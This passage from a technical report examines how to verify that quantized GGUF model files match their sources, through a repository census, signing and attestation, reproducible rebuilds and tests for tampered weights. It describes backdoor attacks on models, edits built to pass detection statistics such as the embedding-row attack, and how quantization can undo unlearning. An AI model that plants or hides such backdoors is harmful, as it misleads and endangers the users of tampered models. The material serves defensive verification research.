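Besides rebuilding individual files, Liu and Tsai checked how many popular repositories publish enough information for an outsider to do the same.

### The census of popular repositories

The census covers the 198 popular GGUF repositories mentioned earlier, ranked by downloads over a 30-day period. From each, Liu and Tsai chose one file, preferably a Q4_K_M version, and downloaded only the first 8 to 16 megabytes, which include the header. They then checked whether an outsider could obtain four things:

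- the unquantized source weights
- the name and version of the quantizer
- the importance matrix, if the repackager used one
- a record of the build environment

No repository provided all four.

| What an outsider can obtain | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Everything the protocol requires | 0 |
| Source weights and any importance matrix, if weights in the base model's repository count | 148 |
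| Source weights and any importance matrix, if only an unquantized GGUF in the same repository counts | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, from the model card | 19 |
| The compiler, target processor or contraction setting used for quantizing | 0 |

The 148 figure is an upper limit because, if a repackager quantized a fine-tuned model, the base model's repository may hold only the parent's weights, and nobody can rebuild the file from those. The 111 figure may be too low, because a verifier can often convert the original release instead of relying on the repackager's unquantized file. Both figures rest on the assumption that a file with no record of an importance matrix was made without one, but repackagers can hide that record.

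Nineteen model cards name the llama.cpp release, and 18 of them use standard templates from two publishers. Another 60 cards mention platforms such as Apple Silicon, but only in connection with running the model. One card gives some build options.

### Why the count is zero

The result follows partly from the method, because GGUF has no standard field for the quantizer's release or the build environment, so no file could pass those checks on its metadata alone. The field "general.quantization_version" gives the revision of the quantization format, not the quantizer's release. Liu and Tsai also searched model cards, since repackagers could have put the information there.

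The protocol also requires a build record for files that may not need one. Of the 198 files, 154 use types that involve a search for the best scale, where the build environment can change the result. Of the other 44, 23 are in Q8_0 or Q4_0. In the rebuilding trial, the Q8_0 file of Qwen2.5-7B matched in every environment tested, so it could have been verified without a build record.

A verifier can also guess the environment and check whether the result matches. The Q4_K_M files of the three small Qwen3.5 models matched with an ordinary x86 build, so at least three of the 198 files can be rebuilt this way. Nobody has measured how many of the others would match. The search is harder for the 179 repositories whose cards don't name a llama.cpp release.

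The 148 repositories with obtainable sources lack only one item on the checklist, a record of the quantizer and its environment. A repackager could add this in a few lines on the model card, listing the llama.cpp release, the compiler and its settings, and the processor type.

### What existing signatures establish

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher lists a model's files with a hash of each and signs the whole list.

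NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalog this way since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models with the same tool but calls the feature experimental.

These signatures cover only the developer's own files, so a repackager's quantized copy needs its own signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, calls on anyone who quantizes a model to sign the result. It distinguishes an integrity claim, that a model has a particular hash, from a provenance claim, that a particular process produced it from particular inputs. In both cases the signature identifies who made the claim but doesn't help users discover whether it is false. If they find out that it is, they can stop trusting that signer.

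Automatic signing by a hosting site has the same limit. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, in which the site signs each upload with the uploader's account identity and records the signing in a public log. This would expose an account that pretends to be Meta, but someone who tampers with a model while quantizing it and uploads it from their own account would still get a valid signature.

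If a repository includes an importance matrix, a signed file list also covers it, but the list doesn't show which quantized files, if any, the repackager made with it.

### The proposal for attested quantization

A proposal on Hugging Face's issue tracker would add a signed link between a quantized model and its source. The repackager would sign a statement, called an attestation, that lists the source model's hash, the quantizer and its version, and the quantization method. Hugging Face would check the signatures when the repackager uploads the file, then mark the file as a verified or unverified quantization of the source.

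The proposal assumes that Hugging Face already signs uploaded models. But in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a model-signing project discussion that was online in December 2025, ralphbean notes that the site did not do this and that the project planned to approach the company about it. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai still found no generally available cryptographic link between a signed source and its quantized copies, so the proposed label was not in general use.

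The proposal relies on *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) for the format of the statement. Sharif submitted this draft as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has no official standing there, though Sharif published a second version in August 2026.

Sharif's format records the hashes of the source and the quantized file, the name and hash of the quantization program, and the size of the errors in each layer. It would improve on most current model cards, since its example names a llama.cpp release, but it does not record the importance matrix or the compiler settings. The program's hash identifies one compiled copy of the quantizer, and a verifier without that copy can't tell from the hash how to build an equivalent one.

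The draft recommends rejecting files with unusually large errors. This could expose crude tampering, but a small edit can leave the errors within the normal range. The check would also miss the attack of Egashira and colleagues, in which the attacker tampers with the source weights, which are then quantized correctly.

A "verified" label could mislead users. Hugging Face could confirm that a repackager signed a statement naming a source and that the source's own signature is valid. But unless someone also rebuilds the file, the repackager could have named that source and published something else.

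### A manifest, independent rebuilders and a public log

Liu and Tsai propose that the repackager sign a manifest of all five inputs to the quantization. The table compares this proposal with the existing signatures and Sharif's draft.

| Input | Signed list of the repository's files | Sharif's draft | Proposed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source weights | Hash, if the repository includes them | Hash | Hash |
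| Recipe | No | Name of the method, such as Q4_K_M | Type of every tensor |
| Importance matrix | Hash, if included, but no link to the quantized file | No | Hash |
| Tokenizer, chat template and metadata | Part of the file's hash | Part of the file's hash | Listed as an input |
| Build environment | No | Name and hash of the program | Release, compiler settings and processor type |

The manifest probably does not need a new signature standard. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that the model signature should cover only the files, and that other information should go in separate signed statements that people can add later. SLSA, an established format for such statements, already has general fields for a build's inputs and settings. According to Liu and Tsai, it lacks only rules that make the importance matrix and build environment mandatory.

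The system would work as follows:

1. The repackager publishes the quantized file, the signed manifest and the inputs it lists.
2. Independent rebuilders quantize the source again and compare the result with the published file.
3. Each rebuilder signs a report of a match or mismatch and adds it to a public log.
4. A user computes the hash of the downloaded file and looks up the reports for that hash.

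The log is append-only, so nobody can quietly remove a report of a mismatch. One rebuild can serve everyone who downloads the same file. If a repackager later replaces the file, as the attacker behind the November trojan did, the new version has a different hash and no reports of its own.

If the inputs can produce only one correct output, one honest rebuilder is enough to detect tampering. Users can't know in advance which rebuilders are honest, so several independent ones are better. If their results differ, anyone can check which is correct by repeating the rebuild.

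A matching rebuild does not show that its inputs are harmless, but the manifest would identify each input, including the chat template, so reviewers could examine it.

### How Debian does it

Debian has a working system of this kind for software. When its build machines compile a package, they save a file that describes the build environment. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) presents a service that recreates that environment, compiles the package again and compares the result bit for bit with the package Debian distributes. For Debian's next release, 97.2% of packages built for standard 64-bit PCs matched in May 2026, as did 98.3% of those that run on any processor.

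Five or six sets of machines run the same rebuilding software for Debian, and users can check the results without compiling anything. *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2026) announces the June version of a status tool that can query several rebuilders. A companion tool can restrict updates to reproducible packages.

Since 9 May, Debian has also kept new packages out of its next release if they can't be reproduced, and existing packages if they have stopped being reproducible (Gevers, 2026, *Re: bits from the release team*). Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and packages that were already unreproducible may stay for now.

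Debian's contributors have fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs across many programs. Making quantization reproducible is easier in one way, because most of the work for GGUF files concerns a single program, llama.cpp. One compiler setting removed most of the differences that Liu and Tsai found.

Organizing the work is harder. Debian's own machines build its packages and record the environment automatically, and the project can reject a package that fails. Repackagers work independently on their own computers. Records they have to write by hand will often be missing, as the model cards show. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend that llama.cpp write its version and build settings into every GGUF file. This would probably help more than asking repackagers for better model cards, though it wouldn't help with files already published.

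The proposed log for quantized models would go further than Debian's current system. Levsen lists comparing rebuilders' results through such logs as future work.

### Checking only a sample of blocks

To save effort, a verifier could rebuild only part of a k-quant file, because each superblock can be computed independently, using only its own weights and the importance values for their columns.

The repackager would first commit to the whole file with a Merkle tree, made by hashing every block and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. The signed manifest includes that hash. The verifier picks blocks at random, requests them and recomputes them from the source. A short list of hashes proves that each block belongs to the file the repackager committed to.

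Suppose a file has N blocks, of which m are altered, and the verifier checks k of them. The first block chosen is unaltered with probability 1 − m/N. As long as the verifier finds only unaltered blocks, the altered ones make up a growing share of the remainder, so each later choice is at least as likely to find one. The probability of missing all of them is therefore at most (1 − m/N)ᵏ, which is no more than exp(−km/N). This gives

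probability of detection ≥ 1 − exp(−km/N)

If m of a file's N blocks are altered, a verifier who checks k blocks at random will miss all the altered ones with a probability of about exp(−km/N). For a 95% chance of detection, this must be 0.05, so k = (N/m) × ln 20, or about 3N/m. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 are altered, the verifier needs to check about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the file.

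The bound is slightly cautious, and the exact number is about 797,000. The table gives exact results for other cases.

| Altered blocks | Blocks to check for 95% detection | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 797,000 | 3% |
| 16 | 4.6 million | 17% |
| 1 | 25.7 million | 95% |

The method works worst against small, targeted changes. A row of 4,096 weights fills only 16 blocks, so if an attacker edits just one row, the verifier must check at least a sixth of the file.

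Sampling also saves less data than you would expect from the percentages, because each sampled block needs hashes to prove that it belongs to the file. With 27 million blocks in the file, each proof takes about 25 hashes of 32 bytes. For 810,000 sampled blocks, the proofs total about 650 megabytes, although including each shared hash only once would make them several times smaller.

The verifier also needs the matching source weights and proof that they are genuine. If the developer published only one hash for the whole source, the verifier needs all 14 gigabytes to check it. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests hashing portions of very large files separately, but this would help only if the portions were tiny. A random sample of 810,000 blocks would include some from nearly every one-megabyte portion, so the verifier would still need almost the whole source.

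Liu and Tsai recommend a full rebuild wherever one is possible, because sampling can't make up for a missing build record and a full rebuild takes little extra effort when the environment is known.

### When secure hardware is the fallback

Rebuilding may not work for GPTQ and AWQ files made on graphics processors. The fallback is to quantize the model in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that signs a statement of what ran.

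For a GPTQ file, the statement would contain the hashes of the quantization program, the source weights, the sample text and the resulting file. The user would check the hardware's signature, then compare the source weights' hash with that of the original release and the resulting file's hash with that of the download. This check would work even if a second run produced a different file. The method could also suit a repackager who can't publish the sample text, because the statement needs only its hash.

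The repackager has to use the secure hardware when quantizing the model, so no one can add such a statement to an existing file. Sharif's draft includes hardware attestation for the computer that runs a model, but its quantization record has no field for attestation.

Liu and Tsai assume, without proving, that the hardware's isolation works, that nobody can forge a statement, and that the statement accurately describes the program and its settings. A flaw in the hardware or a stolen signing key could allow a false statement to pass.

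Even if the statement is true, it only identifies the quantization program, so someone still has to examine the program for errors and hidden changes.

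## Telling a deliberate edit from quantization error

A verifier who cannot rebuild a file can still compare it with the original weights. Quantization changes nearly all of them, so the verifier must determine whether rounding alone explains the differences. For k-quants, the verifier can detect even a single altered code using the original weights and the published scales. For many other formats, the verifier has only statistical tests, which can miss small or well-placed edits.

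### How a small edit changes the codes

Suppose a repackager adds an amount d to a weight before quantizing it, and the quantization step s is much larger than d. The weight's code changes only if the addition moves the weight past the midpoint between two restored values. These midpoints are s apart, and the weight is about equally likely to lie anywhere between them, so the probability of a change is about d/s. When the code changes, the restored value moves by a whole step.

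For example, if an edit adds 0.02 to each of the eight weights in the earlier block and the scale stays at 0.10, the codes for 0.34 and 0.04 go up by one and the other six stay the same. The formula predicts 8 × 0.02/0.10 = 1.6 changes. The restored values rise by 0.20 in total, close to the 0.16 the edit added.

A small edit therefore appears as a few wrong codes rather than a slight shift in every weight, and it barely changes the average error. If d is a hundredth of a step, 1% of the codes change, but the root-mean-square difference from the original weights rises by only 0.06%.

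The individual errors are more informative. Ordinary quantization produces an error of at most half a step unless the weight is clipped, while each wrong code produces an error slightly above half a step.

A repackager can also edit the codes after quantization. Each edit then changes a weight by at least one quantization step, because a smaller change would require adjusting a scale that the weight shares with its neighbors.

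### Detection floors on Qwen2.5-1.5B

Liu and Tsai measured how well a verifier can distinguish deliberate edits from differences caused by build environments. Their verifier quantizes the model again, decodes both files and compares the restored weights. They express each difference in standard deviations of the tensor's weights.

Two unedited Q4_K_M files of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one built with floating-point contraction and one without, differed in 0.22% of their weights, by a median of 0.014 standard deviations. Moving a Q4_K code by one step changed the weight by a median of about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as much. Most differences between unedited files are small because a slightly different scale moves a weight by only a fraction of a step.

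Their main statistic is the share of a tensor's weights that differ by more than 0.1 standard deviations. To find its limits, they moved randomly chosen codes by one step. The detection floor is the smallest share of edited weights at which the statistic ranks an edited tensor above an unedited one at least 99% of the time.

| Type | Median change from a one-step edit, in standard deviations | Detection floor, as a share of weights |
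|---|---|---|
| Q4_K | 0.27 | 0.02% |
| Q5_K | 0.13 | 0.005% |
| Q6_K | 0.06 | 0.05% |

Q6_K has the highest floor because its steps are so small that most one-step edits stay below the 0.1 threshold.

These floors apply when the verifier knows which two environments to compare. Between honest files from the two ARM builds, 0.018% of Q4_K weights exceeded the threshold, but 0.13% to 0.19% did when one file came from an x86 build that used all of its processor's instructions. A verifier who doesn't know the repackager's environment has to tolerate differences in up to 0.19% of the weights, and can reliably detect tampering only if it affects at least about 0.2% of them.

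The model has 1.1 billion Q4_K weights, so about two million one-step edits could pass as variation from honest quantization. If the verifier knows the environments but can't reproduce the repackager's build, the number falls to about 200,000.

A second statistic, the largest single difference in the model, is used to detect large changes to a few weights. It never exceeded 2.36 standard deviations between files without deliberate edits. Moving one weight's code to its farthest possible value gave at least 2.40 standard deviations in every test. The margin is narrow, and all these measurements come from one model family.

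### Edits that the statistics miss

Liu and Tsai also tried edits designed to avoid detection. In one, they multiplied the unit for the scales in every superblock by the same factor, which moves nearly every weight by less than a step. None of their statistics detected a 0.5% increase, which raised perplexity by 0.29%. A 2% increase ruined the model, raising its perplexity above a million, but the statistics detected it easily.

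An attacker can also edit codes in blocks with small scales, where one step changes a weight only slightly. About 4.7 million Q4_K weights, or 0.43%, can move by one step without crossing the threshold. These edits give the attacker less influence, since their total change was four to eight times smaller than that of the same number of randomly placed edits.

A targeted edit was more serious. Qwen2.5-1.5B has tied embeddings, so a token's score is the dot product of its row in the embedding tensor with the model's final internal vector h:

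score = h₁E₁ + h₂E₂ + … + h₁₅₃₆E₁₅₃₆

To raise the score for a particular prompt, an attacker increases the weights where h is positive and decreases those where it is negative. The tensor is stored as Q6_K, and 95.5% of the row's weights can move by one step without changing by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Together, these moves can raise the score by about four points, enough to overtake an answer that leads by less than that.

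With one such edit, the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Another made it replace a correct factual completion with its tenth-ranked alternative. None of the statistics detected either edit, because no weight moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. The method failed on a third prompt, "two plus two equals", even though the calculation had predicted success. Liu and Tsai confirmed the results by placing the decoded, edited row in the full-precision model, but they did not run the edited quantized file.

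### Checking every code in a k-quant tensor

For k-quants, a verifier can apply a stricter test by checking that each code is the nearest one to the original weight, given the stored scale and minimum. This rule, described earlier, still holds if a different environment or importance matrix changes the scales.

The test works as follows:

1. Convert the original release to the unquantized format the repackager used, so that the tensors have the same names and row order.
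2. Read each sub-block's scale and minimum from the published file. The minimum is zero in Q3_K and Q6_K.
3. For each weight, calculate (weight − minimum) ÷ scale in FP32 and round to the nearest integer.
4. If the result is outside the permitted range, replace it with the closest permitted code.
5. Compare it with the published code.

llama.cpp's source code performs this final rounding for all the k-quants from Q2_K to Q6_K, with or without an importance matrix. Floating-point contraction cannot affect it. The only multiplication is of an FP16 number by a small integer, and FP32 can hold the product exactly, so rounding it separately changes nothing. A verifier who performs the same operations in the same order should get the same codes on any processor that follows the standard floating-point rules.

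An honestly quantized file should therefore have no wrong codes, whichever environment produced it. This follows from the source code, and a sensible first step would be to test it on such files from several environments. Checking for wrong codes would catch all the randomly placed edits in Liu and Tsai's tests, as well as the edited embedding row, because each edit moves a code away from the nearest one. It would also catch the attack in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), which deliberately rounds selected weights in the wrong direction.

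Edits made before quantization are also hard to hide. If the scales stay the same and each change is smaller than a quantization step, the expected number of wrong codes is the sum of the absolute changes divided by the step size. An edit whose absolute changes add up to three steps has about a 95% chance of producing at least one wrong code, even if the changes are spread over millions of weights.

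The pattern of wrong codes can suggest their cause, though a wrong code alone does not prove bad intent. Using the wrong revision of the source would normally produce wrong codes in many tensors, while a targeted edit may affect only a few rows.

### What the nearest-code test leaves open

Three kinds of changes can still pass:

- Ties: a weight can lie exactly halfway between two codes. llama.cpp chooses the even integer, so the verifier can predict the code, but other software may choose differently.
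- Zero scales: if a sub-block's scale is zero, all its weights decode to the same value. llama.cpp skips the final rounding here, so the codes can be anything, but they have no effect.
- Altered scales and minimums: as noted earlier, the test does not verify these. Setting a scale to zero would even erase the differences between all the weights in a sub-block.

The test's main weakness is altered scales. In Q4_K, it determines the 4 bits of each code but not the half bit per weight that stores scales and minimums. It still catches a repackager who changes a scale without changing the codes. If the scale rises by 0.5%, a weight with a code of 15 moves by about 0.075 of a step relative to the midpoints, and about 4% of all codes are no longer the nearest to the original weights.

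A verifier can also check the scales by repeating the search with the repackager's importance matrix. If the environments differ, the two searches should choose different scales only when two candidates have almost the same error. A published scale with a clearly larger error than the verifier's needs an explanation. Without the matrix, the verifier can only look for scales that fit their weights unusually badly.

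A careful attacker could still choose among scales that all fit well. Q6_K, for example, has a scale for each sub-block of 16 weights. If a row has 1,536 weights, each sub-block has ten acceptable scales with unrelated rounding errors, and the attacker always picks the scale that most favors a chosen token, the token's score rises by about a seventh as much as it would from moving every code by one step. By this rough estimate, the four points in the embedding attack would shrink to about half a point. But an attacker could make similar choices in many other tensors, so half a point is not a limit for the whole model.

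Older GGUF types need a different check. For Q8_0, and for Q4_0 without an importance matrix, the quantizer rounds the weights before it rounds the scale to FP16. The verifier should recalculate the whole block from the original weights, which is easy because the quantizer does no search. For Q4_0, Q4_1, Q5_0 and Q5_1 with an importance matrix, the quantizer adjusts the scale after choosing the codes and does not round the weights again. A code in an unedited file may therefore not give the value nearest the original weight, so the strict test does not apply.

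The test also fails for GPTQ. As in the earlier two-weight example, an unedited file can contain many codes that are not the nearest to the original weights, and each of an attacker's edits can look just like one of these. A verifier who can't reproduce the GPTQ run has to look for a pattern across the whole matrix.

### Finding a rank-one edit in a matrix

Some edits have a simple pattern. ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model, adds a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. Such a matrix has rank one. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) gives the change to the original matrix W as

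ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k), where r = v − Wk

Here k is the input vector that represents the fact's subject, and v is the output that would make the model give the new answer. C describes how the matrix's usual inputs vary, and the formula uses it to limit the effect on other facts. Multiplying ΔW by k gives r, the change in output that the editor wants.

A verifier can look for a rank-one edit by subtracting the original matrix from the decoded quantized one. The difference contains the edit plus the quantization error. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. Random errors are spread over thousands of directions, while a rank-one edit has a single nonzero singular value, equal to the edit's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

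Consider a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a quantization step of 0.0054, or 0.27 standard deviations. If the errors are evenly distributed within a step, their standard deviation is e = 0.0054/√12 = 0.00156. For independent errors, the largest singular value is close to

2e√4096 = 2 × 0.00156 × 64 ≈ 0.20

*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) proves that a low-rank change affects the largest singular value of a large random matrix only if the norm of the change exceeds a threshold. For a square matrix with independent errors, the threshold is e√4096, or about 0.10 here. An edit whose norm t is above the threshold raises the largest singular value to about t + 0.00995/t, where 0.00995 is the square of the unrounded threshold.

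| Norm of the edit | Share of the matrix's norm | Largest singular value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.10 | 0.12% | 0.200 |
| 0.12 | 0.15% | 0.203 |
| 0.15 | 0.18% | 0.216 |
| 0.20 | 0.24% | 0.250 |
| 0.50 | 0.61% | 0.520 |

The original matrix has a norm of 0.02 × 4,096 = 81.9, so the threshold is about 0.12% of that. The largest singular value of pure error would vary by only about 0.0003 between random matrices of this size, so even the increase to 0.203 would be detectable.

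At the threshold, the edit changes the output for its own input k by about a tenth of k's length. Quantization error changes the output by the same amount but spreads the change over 4,096 directions. Because the edit concentrates its change in one direction, it can have a noticeable effect even below the threshold.

A direct measurement is much more sensitive if the verifier suspects that a particular fact was edited and knows the input and output directions the edit would use. Random error along one such pair of directions has a standard deviation of only 0.00156, so an edit with a norm of 0.005 would be more than three standard deviations from zero.

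The singular-value test is far weaker than the nearest-code test where both apply. An edit with a norm of 0.10 and entries of equal size would change each weight by 0.000024, or 1/221 of a quantization step, but would still produce about 76,000 wrong codes in a k-quant matrix.

The calculation assumes independent errors of similar size and an edit in a direction unrelated to them. In practice, quantization step sizes vary between blocks, so some rows or columns have much larger errors, and GPTQ deliberately makes the errors in a row depend on one another. A verifier should therefore quantize the original with the same method and use the singular values of that error as the baseline. The verifier's codes do not have to match the release's, although different calibration text or settings could change the baseline somewhat.

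### How large real edits are

Measurements of edited models suggest that ordinary fact edits are well above the detection threshold. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made single-fact edits with ROME and examined the edited matrices without using the originals. In GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, the matrix's strongest singular direction had a similarity of 0.98 to the edit, which suggests that the edit was stronger than anything already in the matrix. A random matrix like the one in the example has a largest singular value of 2.56, and an edit of that size would be about 26 times the threshold.

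The similarity was only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread across several of the strongest directions. Removing only the strongest direction left 95% of the edits working, while removing the strongest 15 left 6%. In Qwen2.5, 25% still worked after the strongest 15 were removed. Youssef and colleagues did not report the edits' norms, but an edit among a matrix's strongest directions should stand out after a verifier subtracts the original matrix.

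*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) measured the norms of Llama 3 8B matrices after thousands of successive edits. The edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original norm with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, and to twice the norm with AlphaEdit. If 10,000 AlphaEdit changes in unrelated directions doubled the norm, the average change would be about 1.7% of the original norm. If they all reinforced one another, the average would be only 0.01%, below the threshold. The size of a single edit therefore can't be determined from the total growth, and a malicious editor could aim for a smaller one.

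Some edits affect only a few rows. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a backdoor inserted into Microsoft's Phi-2 by changing about 5,600 weights, or 0.0002% of its parameters. The model's predictions hardly changed on eight ordinary prompts, but comparing each row with the original revealed three outliers, the most extreme of which was 226 standard deviations from the average.

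That comparison used full-precision weights. Quantization error would make it less sensitive, but it should still reveal some edits in a quantized model. If an attacker moves every code in a row by one step, the row's root-mean-square error rises from about 0.29 to 1.04 steps. Checking each row's error could catch a version of the embedding attack that moves most of the row's codes. Liu and Tsai also suggest that looking for clusters of edits might lower their detection floors.

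In Tanveer's tests, the weight comparison flagged two backdoored models and a harmlessly fine-tuned one, which scored similarly to one of the backdoored models. Flagging the harmless model would be correct when checking a claim of faithful quantization, because undeclared fine-tuning also makes that claim false. The similar scores show only that a verifier cannot infer a change's purpose from its size.

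The direction of a weight change can help distinguish a deliberate edit from quantization error. *Watch the Weights* (2025) used the strongest directions in the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base to detect backdoor triggers in prompts and questions about topics the model had been trained to forget. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates such directions into the tokens they promote, using four directions from each of two matrices per layer. In a quantized model, directions much stronger than the quantization error should remain readable, but the error would obscure weaker ones.

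### Edits that rounding erases

Quantization can also weaken an edit that someone made at full precision. Tanveer tested this on six modified models by rounding their weights to 8 or 4 bits and converting them back. Before rounding, only Phi-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini produced the attacker's exact text. After 4-bit rounding, all the tested models scored zero. After 8-bit rounding, Phi-2 scored 0.7, a score that means it produced the first two-thirds of the text, while Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini scored zero.

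These results are weak evidence about GGUF files, because Tanveer used a single scale for each tensor. If a tensor's largest weight is ten standard deviations from zero, the 4-bit step is 1.4 standard deviations, about five times the typical Q4_K step. About half of normally distributed weights then round to zero. Such coarse rounding may have damaged the models themselves, and Tanveer does not present it as a reliable way to remove backdoors.

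Better evidence comes from unlearning, which modifies a model so that it no longer reproduces selected training data. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. The modified models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision but 83% after 4-bit quantization. In one test on the Harry Potter books, 4-bit quantization raised the share from 13% to about 89%. Quantizing to 8 bits left the unlearning largely intact.

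Zhang and colleagues explain that these methods change the weights so little that most weights still round to the same codes. The methods typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while Llama 3 8B's original training peaked at 0.0003.

The identical codes may be only part of the explanation. The few codes that change move by a whole step, which roughly preserves the edit's average effect on the weights. Quantization also adds errors much larger than the edit, and these may be enough to bring back knowledge that the model only barely suppresses. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method makes forgetting less sensitive to small changes in the weights, and the forgetting then survives 4-bit quantization much better, even though the method perturbs only about 0.1% of the parameters.

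Other follow-ups show that developers can make such edits more durable:

- *QUAIL* (2026) trains for a larger difference between the modified and original outputs, so that the weight changes cross rounding boundaries. It substantially reduced the recovery of forgotten knowledge at 4 bits.
- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) restricts the changes to a few directions, which makes them larger, and finds that more of the unlearning survives.
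- *KUDA* (2026) changes the model's internal representations of the targeted knowledge. Its tests found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit quantization somewhat reduced the model's general abilities.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results at 4 bits. On a 100-point scale, remaining knowledge of news articles rose from about 19 to 29, but knowledge from books fell from about 31 to 25.

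Fact edits also weaken as precision falls. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) tested batches of 50 edits made with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The edits weakened most sharply between 4 and 2 bits, and faster under GPTQ than under AWQ.

A user can't rely on quantization to remove a malicious edit. An attacker can make the edit survive with the techniques that unlearning researchers use, or can change the codes after quantization, when no further rounding will erase the change. Quantization can also undo a developer's safety edit, even when every code in the file is correct.

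## Backdoors that arise in the quantization step

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only under a condition its author chose. An attacker can use quantization to create one in two ways. They can add the backdoor while rounding untampered weights, or they can alter the full-precision weights beforehand so that ordinary quantization activates it.

### Choosing how each weight rounds

In the earlier eight-weight block, where the quantization step is 0.10, a quantizer could store 0.34 as either 0.30 or 0.40. Rounding to the nearest value gives 0.30. Choosing 0.40 instead raises the error from 0.04 to 0.06, which is still less than one step. One such choice has little effect on the model, but an attacker can coordinate choices across millions or billions of weights.

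*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* describes QuRA, an attack that adds a backdoor during quantization. The attacker tampers with the quantization program, not the original model. A user gives the program a clean model and a small set of sample data. The program rounds some weights in directions that make the quantized model output a particular label whenever a trigger appears in the input. It rounds the remaining weights to preserve accuracy, and the model needs no retraining.

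The researchers tested three image classifiers on three datasets each, and the text classifier BERT on six tasks. The success rate is how often the model assigned the attacker's label to inputs containing the trigger. The table compares accuracy with that of an ordinary quantized model.

| Model | Success at 4 bits | Largest accuracy loss at 4 bits | Success at 8 bits | Largest accuracy loss at 8 bits |
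|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 78–96% | 1.9 points | 35–95% | 32.9 points |
| VGG-16 (images) | 90–100% | 0.9 points | 61–99% | 9.6 points |
| ViT (images) | Over 99.9% | None | 98–99.9% | 0.5 points |
| BERT (text) | 85–100% | 1.3 points | 71–99.9% | 27.0 points |

The best-known result is for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. When quantized to 4 bits, the model assigned the attacker's label to every image with the trigger. Its accuracy on normal images was 63.2%, compared with 64.1% after ordinary quantization.

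The BERT results need more caution. BERT is a small, older model that only classified texts here, so the results are weak evidence of how well QuRA would work on a model that generates text. Some of the tasks also have only two labels. On one of them, the unmodified model already gave the attacker's label to 49% of the texts with the trigger, so the 73% success rate at 8 bits overstates the attack's effect.

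The attack can change each weight less at 8 bits because the steps are smaller. With 8-bit codes, the step in the eight-weight block would be 0.70 ÷ 127 = 0.0055, and the program could only choose between about 0.336 and 0.342 for the weight 0.34. Each choice has about an eighteenth of the effect it has at 4 bits, so the program has to sacrifice accuracy on many more weights to make the backdoor work. On one dataset, the attack on ResNet-18 reached 95% success at 8 bits, but the model's accuracy fell from 53% to 20%, which any user would notice. But ViT lost almost no accuracy, so 8-bit quantization does not rule the attack out.

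### Which checks detect dishonest rounding

An accuracy test would miss most of the 4-bit backdoors. The researchers also tried five backdoor detectors. Neural Cleanse, which calculates the smallest image change that would make the model choose each label, flagged seven of the nine image models. UMD correctly identified the backdoor in four of the nine. The other three, TED, MNTD and DBS, performed poorly. When the researchers redesigned the triggers to avoid detection, Neural Cleanse flagged none of the models and UMD became much less reliable.

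Checks on the weights are more promising. The researchers suggest comparing the quantized weights with the originals to find errors that are too large or follow a suspicious pattern. For k-quants, the nearest-code test described earlier does exactly this, and a rebuild would also fail to match.

Some legitimate quantizers also choose rounding directions. QuRA's approach is based on AdaRound, which rounds some weights away from the nearest value to preserve accuracy. As with GPTQ, the verifier has to rerun AdaRound to tell legitimate rounding from an attack. Liu and Tsai call QuRA a natural attack to try against their statistical tests, but they tested only a simpler related attack, the embedding edit described earlier.

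In QuRA's scenario, an innocent repackager may use a malicious quantization program. A verifier who rebuilds the file with the same program could reproduce the backdoor and get a match. The verifier should therefore use a quantizer compiled from the official source code.

### A source prepared to change when quantized

With nearest rounding and a scale of 0.10, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.30. Many full-precision models therefore have the same quantized version, and they don't all behave alike. An attacker can look for one that behaves well even though its quantized version does not. This is called a quantization-conditioned backdoor. It may not need a special input, because quantization can be the trigger.

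Earlier attacks of this kind on language models worked only for formats with simple rounding, where the attacker can calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing its quantized value. The scale search in k-quants makes that calculation impractical. Egashira and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* that approximate limits are enough, so the format's complexity does not protect against these attacks.

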